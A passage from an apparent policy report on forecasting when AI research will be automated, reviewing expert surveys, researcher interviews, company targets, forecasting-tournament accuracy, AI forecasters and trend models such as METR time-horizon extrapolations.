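| Every task, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median (Adamczewski) | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for occupations, against the published 2116.)

The first column matters most for a threshold, because the safeguards have to be ready if AI arrives early. In that column, the date moves from 2031 to 2048, partly because of the occupations answers and partly because the median doesn't reflect how confident the minority is. A quarter of respondents gave more than a 60% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave less than 1%. A lawmaker has no good way to tell which group is right. This is a reason to prefer the mean when setting a threshold, because it gives some weight to people who expect early automation.

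### What researchers say in interviews

Interviews are a poor way to estimate when AI research will be automated, but they can show what people think will happen before then. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

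Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they found partly by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion" and partly by asking participants for more names. People who take the idea seriously were probably more likely to be found and to accept the invitation, so the result is not an estimate of opinion in the field.

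Seventeen participants expected a similar path, in which AI gets very good at coding, then takes on whole pieces of research, then runs the full research cycle. On this view, AI research would be one of the first kinds of skilled work to be automated, whereas the survey respondents had put similar work among the last. One participant from an AI company thought a model that was really good at coding would already be most of the way to doing machine-learning research.

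Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder. Two of them thought that having ideas was easier than telling good ones from bad ones. A PhD student pointed out that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which ideas are good. David Owen had earlier interviewed eight researchers for Epoch AI about how the tasks within AI research differ and when AI would be able to do them. Interviews with so few people can help describe the work, but they can't establish precisely when it will be automated.

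Participants at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Both groups had the same public evidence, but the company researchers had also seen unreleased models, and this gap in access may grow. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep these models internal, a survey of conference authors would mostly collect the views of people who hadn't used them.

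Participants were split on whether fixed "red lines" for automated research are a good idea. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the risk behind it. Another worried that a line could block useful work if it were set too early, or come too late to help.

### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

Company leaders give much earlier dates than survey respondents do. Sarma and colleagues noted in early 2026 that some leaders expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most economically valuable work, within one to four years. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about fourteen years before the date by which survey respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could produce a machine-learning paper on its own.

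Insiders know things that outsiders don't, because they use the newest models every day and remember which objections turned out to be wrong. One former company researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs can compare the present with two and four years ago and recall what sceptics argued each time.

But AI company staff also have reasons to be optimistic. A startup founder in the same study said that AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year, so they have to manage investors' expectations. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to take a job at an AI company, so agreement among the staff is weaker evidence than it seems.

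Academics have their own pressures. One participant said that bringing up the idea of an intelligence explosion in academic circles could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor called scepticism part of the culture. Sarma and colleagues observe that even people inside the same organisation, with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

Some statements by insiders are hard to dismiss as marketing. Kahn reported that OpenAI's Pachocki, in an essay calling for a slowdown and mandatory rules, wrote that the core challenge of automating AI research is keeping people involved, "not 'getting there'." A company that only wanted to impress investors would have little reason to ask for such rules, though warnings about a product's power can be good publicity.

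On balance, insiders' forecasts deserve more weight than outsiders' on the engineering half of research, where insiders can watch working systems improve from month to month. Their advantage is smaller on research judgement, because if no existing system does that well, insiders are extrapolating too.

### OpenAI's research intern, a target that came due

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and on September 6, 2026, it announced that it had met the goal. This is one of the few dated statements about automated research that can be checked. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research work under a person's direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

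OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the goal, "according to our measurements". It published extensive data about how its researchers use AI agents, but no threshold, such as a success rate below which it would have declared the goal missed. The data also show that over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the intern's successful tasks of four to eight hours. The definition allows for human direction, but a stricter judge who wanted days of work without help might have decided that OpenAI had missed the goal.

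OpenAI met its goal on time, but it defined the goal and measured the result itself. This is some evidence that the company can forecast engineering work a year ahead. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI will meet its March 2028 goal of an automated researcher. According to Kahn, that system would have to set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. This includes the part of the job that most of Field and colleagues' participants singled out as different. In September 2026, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produced.

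OpenAI's March 2028 date is also a target rather than a forecast. The company attached no probability to it, so nobody can score it for calibration. OpenAI can make success more likely by putting more people and chips behind the goal, and it can decide what counts as a researcher when the date comes.

### Using survey answers to set a threshold

Survey questions rarely match companies' thresholds. The closest match is between the survey question about automating the job of AI researcher and Anthropic's test of whether models could replace its whole research staff. But the survey question requires machines to be cheaper than people, while Anthropic counts models that cost up to five times as much as its staff. AI could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold well before it meets the survey's.

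The surveys have no question about when a threshold based on acceleration would be reached. They include one on whether technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years if AI did nearly all research and development, and the median answer was "about even chance" in every wave. But that question applies only once automation is almost complete, and progress could double long before then.

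Grace and colleagues also asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of a given input. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort would have had one of the smallest effects. If they are right, a large labour uplift would produce a much smaller acceleration. The evidence is shaky, though, because so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

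The surveys are most useful for the early end of the range. In 2023 the respondents as a group gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027. Those tasks include AI research, so the answers imply at least a 10% chance of automated AI research by 2027, and a higher chance of partial automation. A legislator could see from this that a rule taking effect in 2028 might come too late, even with the argument between 2047 and 2116 unsettled.

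The surveys are too infrequent to serve as a warning that AI is about to cross a threshold. The first two waves were six years apart, and by early 2026 more than two years had passed since the third, while the safeguards a rule requires may take eighteen months to build. The respondents were also selected for having published a paper rather than for forecasting well, which is how the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panels qualified.

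## How accurate have forecasting panels and tournaments been?

Forecasting panels have usually expected AI progress to come later than it did. In a large 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average chance of less than 10% to the AI results that later occurred. In autumn 2025, forecasters on the platform Metaculus predicted that OpenAI would rate a model High for self-improvement more than two years later than it did. People who already expected fast progress did better, at least on benchmarks. But most of the record concerns test scores rather than research, and it is too short to show how much to adjust the dates that forecasters give today.

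### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants could change their answers until October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out.

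By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They included questions on three AI benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that September. The probabilities below are those each group gave to the result that AI later achieved, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

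| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four, superforecasters by more. The biggest surprise was the Olympiad, where several AI systems got a perfect score a year later, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

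The Brier score shows how costly that miss was. Treating the medal as a yes-or-no question, with 1 for "it happened", the superforecasters' score is

(0.023 − 1)² = (−0.977)² ≈ 0.955

and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835, both far worse than the 0.25 for an answer of 50%. If AI had not won gold, though, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005, which is almost perfect. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 2.3% to many different events should see about one in 43 of them happen, so a single terrible score doesn't prove that someone is badly calibrated. Four misses in the same direction are more worrying.

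The participants expected too much of climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: assume that nothing changes, and assume that the current trend continues. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat extending the trend. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

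The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk to trust, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

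### Earlier contests on the same benchmarks

An earlier contest had a similar result to the 2022 one. In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted benchmark scores. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and that many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. Sarma and colleagues note that the actual scores were far into the upper tail of the forecasts.

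Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were much better. The best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The best MMLU score, 86.4%, fell at his 66th percentile. A well-calibrated forecaster's results should mostly land near the middle of the forecast, although two results can't establish calibration.

According to Sarma and colleagues, the crowd on Metaculus was also among the best calibrated, while superforecasters on Hypermind, another platform, underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year of the contests, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Some people could evidently forecast these benchmarks reasonably well, but skill at forecasting elections and wars, which is how many superforecasters earned the title, didn't carry over quickly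 to AI.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a more frequent survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which AI scientists, economists, industry and policy experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer new questions in rounds called waves.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers Wave 4, a survey that ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030.

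The panel's error was smaller than it sounds. One reader of the institute's post objected that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. When the panel made its forecasts, four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved only two problems that no model had solved before.

The objection has some merit, because one problem is worth almost seven percentage points. If a model had a 14% chance on each problem and the problems were independent, it would solve five or more about one time in twenty. The panel had to forecast the best score by any model, which makes a lucky high score more likely. Still, the question can no longer resolve below 33%, or five problems, and the median expert had expected about two.

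Wave 8 ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives two sets of medians about METR's 80% time horizon:

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which AI reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months of the year left, that was already above the public's median forecast for year-end and about 90% of the experts' median. Mythos is near the top of what METR's tasks can measure, so it may be impossible to tell precisely when a later model reaches eight hours.

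The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means doubling roughly every seven months. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours sometime in 2030 means only about 1.2 doublings in three to four years, or one every two and a half to three years. Some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, and the medians for the two questions may come from different people. But the experts seem to have extended the trend when asked about this year and relied on general caution when asked about a distant date. The superforecasters' answers imply a milder slowdown, to a doubling every 10 to 20 months.

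Superforecasters had therefore become less cautious than experts on this question, reversing the pattern of 2022. They also expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) slightly earlier, with a median of 2047 compared with the experts' 2050. The panel defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group gave an 80% chance. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), rather than 50%.

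In mathematics, AI has already outpaced some of the panel's 2025 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter of experts predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath, a very hard benchmark, by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a 98% score on the hardest tier in September 2026. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions, by 2040. AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions in passing that the proof came via Claude and is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

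In 2025, the panel's experts predicted, on average, that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that a scenario of "rapid" AI progress best matched reality. The institute at first described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The institute corrected the wording and maintained that its main findings still held.

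### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Not everyone was late. For a survey run by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their medians with the results on five benchmarks related to AI research:

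| Benchmark | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. These forecasters did much better than those in the 2022 tournament, but they were predicting only a year ahead and had already seen reasoning models.

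Their forecasts were less accurate for outcomes other than benchmark results. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it sooner. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about human-level AI, if one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. So a good record of predicting benchmark scores doesn't show whose prediction of when AI research will be automated is more reliable.

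### Conditional forecasts and the METR pilot

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens. Such forecasts help in choosing a threshold because they show which test result would change people's minds about what comes next.

In a 2025 pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked participants to forecast whether a threefold acceleration would occur before 2029, meaning six years' worth of growth in effective compute within two years. METR first collected unconditional forecasts, then asked participants to forecast again supposing that AI had passed various tests.

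| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats people at RE-Bench's day-long tasks | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Above 50% | Some much more sceptical |

The two groups would almost agree if AI succeeded at month-long projects. They would learn little from success on RE-Bench, because many participants already expected AI to saturate it by 2027. A threshold tied to RE-Bench would therefore have given little information about acceleration, even if AI had crossed it on schedule.

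The numbers also carry information about the assumption itself. If A is the acceleration and B is success at month-long projects, a consistent forecaster's probabilities must satisfy

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

With P(A) at 8% and P(A | B) at 18%, P(B) can't be more than 8/18, or about 44%. Otherwise P(A | B) × P(B) alone would exceed 8%. A superforecaster who gave both median answers would therefore think AI probably won't beat people at month-long research projects in time. The median answers may come from different people, so this is only an illustration.

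The pilot had only eight experts. Even if METR had picked them at random from a large population, a roughly 93% confidence interval for that population's median would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. On several questions the participants disagreed by factors of hundreds or more, so that interval could include almost any plausible value. The sample also wasn't random, since METR chose people partly for their experience in forecasting AI, and only one had a doctorate in computer science. The pilot can help researchers decide which tests are worth building, but its 20% and 8% figures aren't reliable enough to write into law.

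Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert in the panel's ninth wave expected Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and $70 billion if it is rapid. At most one of those conditions will occur, so no one will be able to check the difference between the two forecasts.

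### Forecasting what a company will declare

Some forecasts are about the thresholds themselves. In autumn 2025, when 42 people had answered Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025), their median dates for self-improvement were April 2029 for the High threshold and October 2032 for Critical. When 45 people had answered, also that autumn, the medians were December 2028 and September 2031.

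OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on November 17, 2026. *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the card rates GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, below High. The High rating came less than three months after OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High, and more than two years before either Metaculus median.

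A small play-money market on Manifold, *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level*, came closer. In December 2025 its traders gave a 31% chance that OpenAI would report a model at the High risk level before 2027, and their median date was in the first half of 2028.

These are forecasts of an announcement, which can come well after the capability:

date of declaration = date of capability + time to notice it + time to decide and publish

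A company may use a strong model internally for months before it publishes a system card. It may also need more tests. OpenAI gathered further evidence for more than three weeks between assessing that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity and deciding that it was. OpenAI also defines High self-improvement by the effect on its researchers, who need time to change how they work after a capable model exists. But a company that can't rule out a capability may declare it early to be safe, and Anthropic's policy allows it to declare a crossing that it only expects.

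A company's incentives can also affect how it rates its models' risks, although forecasters can exaggerate this effect. In the AI Digest survey, the median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, but OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI suggests that respondents overestimated the company's incentives to underreport, though it thinks the forecast was too low mainly because they underestimated how much models could help people without expertise.

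Sometimes a forecast can't be checked because the category it depends on has been removed. The same respondents gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would rate a model high for persuasion, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025.

Forecasters don't always predict AI milestones too late, as forecasts about Google DeepMind's capability levels show. In October 2025, traders on Manifold's *When will a Google AI system achieve an "Autonomy level 1"* gave a 24% chance that Google would report reaching its first machine-learning research level before July 2026, and Google did not. In October 2026, FutureSearch (2026), a company that makes forecasts with AI, put the chance of any such report by the end of 2027 at 31%, and noted that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached. Google rewrote the levels in September 2025, so traders who bet on the February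 2025 wording also had to guess how the company would apply the new text.

Resolution criteria can exclude events that closely resemble what people had in mind. In the panel's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Similarly, FutureSearch gave only a 43% chance that OpenAI's "research intern" announcement satisfied a milestone that required an "autonomous" system.

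If a law's duties begin when a company reports a crossing, legislators need the declaration date to know when the duties will start. They also need the capability date to know when the safeguards should be ready. Using the Metaculus question for both dates would ignore the months between them.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make such forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters on questions about future events. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Extrapolating the trend, they estimated that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

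AI reached that level a little before that central date. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems could no longer be distinguished from superforecasters based on the data. The best of these systems came from the company Cassi AI.

Good Judgment disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*, though it sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. It objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the superforecasters made them largely alone, although research has found that they do better in teams. It also objects that the institute shows AI systems the current market price on some questions, and that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench,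 including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, had beaten the price they were shown, after correcting for the number of tests.

Metaculus runs a more recent comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same new questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap had shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and to 0.26 by summer, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. De Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places on August 20 in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots.

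These tests are more convincing than earlier claims of parity, many of which came from asking models about events that had already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) warns that a model tested this way may have found the answer in its training data or in search results.

AI forecasters have a practical advantage for setting thresholds because they can update a forecast whenever a new model comes out, while a survey of researchers takes months. But most of the questions on which AI systems have been shown to forecast well resolve within weeks or months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional forecasts among the types that still need testing. A forecast of when AI research will double in pace is conditional in many ways, takes years to resolve, and has no past cases to provide a base rate.

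### Should today's dates move earlier?

The argument for adjusting the forecasts upward is that forecasters were too low on MATH in 2021, on all four AI results from the 2022 tournament, on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2025 and on OpenAI's High rating. Forecasting platforms do not generally show this bias. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which probabilities generally matched how often events happened, although some highly consequential areas showed a systematic bias.

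The misses aren't independent, because the same advance, larger and better-trained language models, raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY and led to the Olympiad medal. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all of them happening, which would be strong evidence against their forecasts. If one breakthrough would bring all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability they gave the least likely result. Two or three surprises about language models, counted many times, are weaker evidence of a permanent bias than the same number of independent misses would be.

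The benchmarks are also a selected sample. People write forecasting questions about tests that current models fail but that seem within reach, and AI companies then work to raise scores on those tests. Respondents to the AI Digest survey made this point about SWE-Bench Verified. Forecasting questions rarely cover skills that are hard to test, such as choosing which research programme to pursue, and progress on those skills might be slower.

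Benchmark scores can also improve faster than performance on real work. RE-Bench has clear goals and quick feedback, whereas an AI researcher may deal with millions of lines of code and several tasks at once. Epoch AI therefore cautions that a high score doesn't imply that AI can automate research. But by its revenue figures, customers were paying almost twice as much for AI as even a group of unusually bullish forecasters had expected, which is hard to explain if AI had improved only on tests.

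Some forecasters have already adjusted their estimates. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters on the panel raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did, so moving their new dates two years earlier would correct the same mistake twice. The AI Digest respondents' median benchmark forecast needed almost no correction.

A miss also doesn't show how much to correct later forecasts. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected a High rating in 42 months, and it took 13. They expected a Critical rating in 84 months, in October 2032. Subtracting the same 29-month error from that forecast gives May 2030. Shortening the wait by the same proportion instead gives December 2027, nearly two and a half years earlier.

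The record therefore supports giving more probability to early dates, especially when the forecasters haven't changed their views since 2022, but it doesn't justify moving every median by the same number of years.

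## How do trend models arrive at a date?

To estimate when AI will automate AI research, a trend modeller picks a measurable quantity, such as the length of the tasks AI can do, and fits a curve to its growth. The modeller then decides what level would count as automation and calculates when the curve will reach it. Most models also add feedback, since AI that helps with research should make the curve steeper. Every step involves judgement, but a reader who doubts the date can find and change the numbers that produced it, which is much harder with a survey of people's forecasts.

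### Extending METR's time-horizon trend

The best-known trend is the growth of METR's time horizon. METR's March 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had also seen reasonable arguments that the 50% horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025, but it didn't. By April 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters were using doubling times of 4 to 4.5 months.

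Turning the trend into a date takes one line of arithmetic:

wait = d × log₂(H / h)

A trend model calculates how many times today's horizon must double to reach the horizon that counts as automation, then multiplies that number by the doubling time. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. If an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours, the horizon must grow 645-fold, which takes 9.3 doublings. The trend reaches that horizon in June 2029 if each doubling takes four months, and in October 2031 if each takes seven.

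The doublings may also get quicker. Long tasks require general skills, such as noticing a mistake and recovering from it, and an AI that has them might find a two-year task hardly more difficult than a one-year task. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take at most 40 months (4 / 0.1), so AI would reach any horizon at all by September 2029. Forecasters call this superexponential growth. It changes the dates a great deal:

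| 80% horizon required | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | 4 months, then 10% quicker each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | September 2029 | April 2028 | November 2027 |
| One year | October 2031 | June 2029 | June 2028 |
| Three years | September 2032 | December 2029 | August 2028 |

Nobody knows which column is right. Thomas Kwa, who built the simpler model that METR published in February 2026, found that changing the superexponential growth setting in the AI Futures Project's model could move its forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

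### Which horizon would be enough?

It is also hard to say which row is right. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the cut to the "impressiveness" of a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. By August, the same three forecasters doubted that any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder.

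One difficulty for trend models is that equal proportional increases in the time a task takes humans don't make it equally harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, allowing the relation between human time and difficulty for AI to curve. A 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models now handle tasks well over 30 minutes long, so this casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent doubling time.

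Another difficulty is that METR's original tasks mostly had answers a computer could check, and much of research doesn't. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model could therefore have a horizon of months on programming and still lack the judgement to run a research project. That would matter more for the Superhuman AI Researcher than for the Automated Coder, which doesn't need good ideas.

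### A date from three numbers

The AI Futures Project's answer was to extrapolate something closer to the milestone itself. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use coding uplift, which is labour uplift on software engineering alone. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the excess over 1 is what grows exponentially. Three numbers then give a date:

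wait = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift that would correspond to an Automated Coder, and d is the doubling time of the excess, which is uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were 2 for u, 20 for U, and five months for d. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months after looking at Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. But the last survey followed Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Dating that model to when the trend would have reached its level gives a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five, partly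 because other researchers felt progress was slower than the surveys implied.

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

| Assumption changed | Date of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None (2 today, 20 required, five months) | May 2028 |
| Required uplift is 32 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | May 2029 |

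The required uplift is a guess, but it makes little difference to the date. Today's uplift is a larger source of error. The figure of 4 comes from Anthropic's staff, the figure of 1.2 is the top of a range from a METR study, and the two give dates for the Automated Coder that are twenty months apart. Researchers could in principle resolve this disagreement by measuring today's uplift better, but no measurement today can show which time horizon an Automated Coder needs.

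### The full AI Futures Model

The project's full model has 33 parameters and simulates the loop between AI and AI research. It starts from forecasts of how many people and how much computing power the leading AI company will have, and then repeats four steps:

- Human engineers and AI agents together supply coding labour. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows.
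- Coding labour and computing power go into experiments, and research taste determines how much the company learns from each one.
- The results make software more efficient, which adds to effective compute.
- Higher effective compute gives the next round more capable AI coders with better research taste.

The modellers use three methods to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, based on time horizon, coding uplift and revenue. For the revenue method, they observe that the leading company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model combines them. Because the parameters are uncertain, the model runs many times with values drawn from ranges, which produces a spread of dates. The forecasters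 then adjust that spread for anything they think the model leaves out.

Their forecasts for the Automated Coder in August 2026, which assumed that nobody deliberately slows development, were:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

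The three forecasters' medians differ by more than two years and their late dates by forty years, but their early dates, which matter most for choosing an effect date, are within five months of one another. Because all three work from the same model, this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

Kokotajlo was encouraged that the three ways of setting the requirement gave similar dates. He hadn't calculated the dates while choosing the parameters, so deliberate tuning is unlikely, but this doesn't rule out an error in the parts of the model that all three methods share.

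### METR's model with eight parameters

Kwa's model for METR keeps the loop but drops most of the detail. It has three equations:

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

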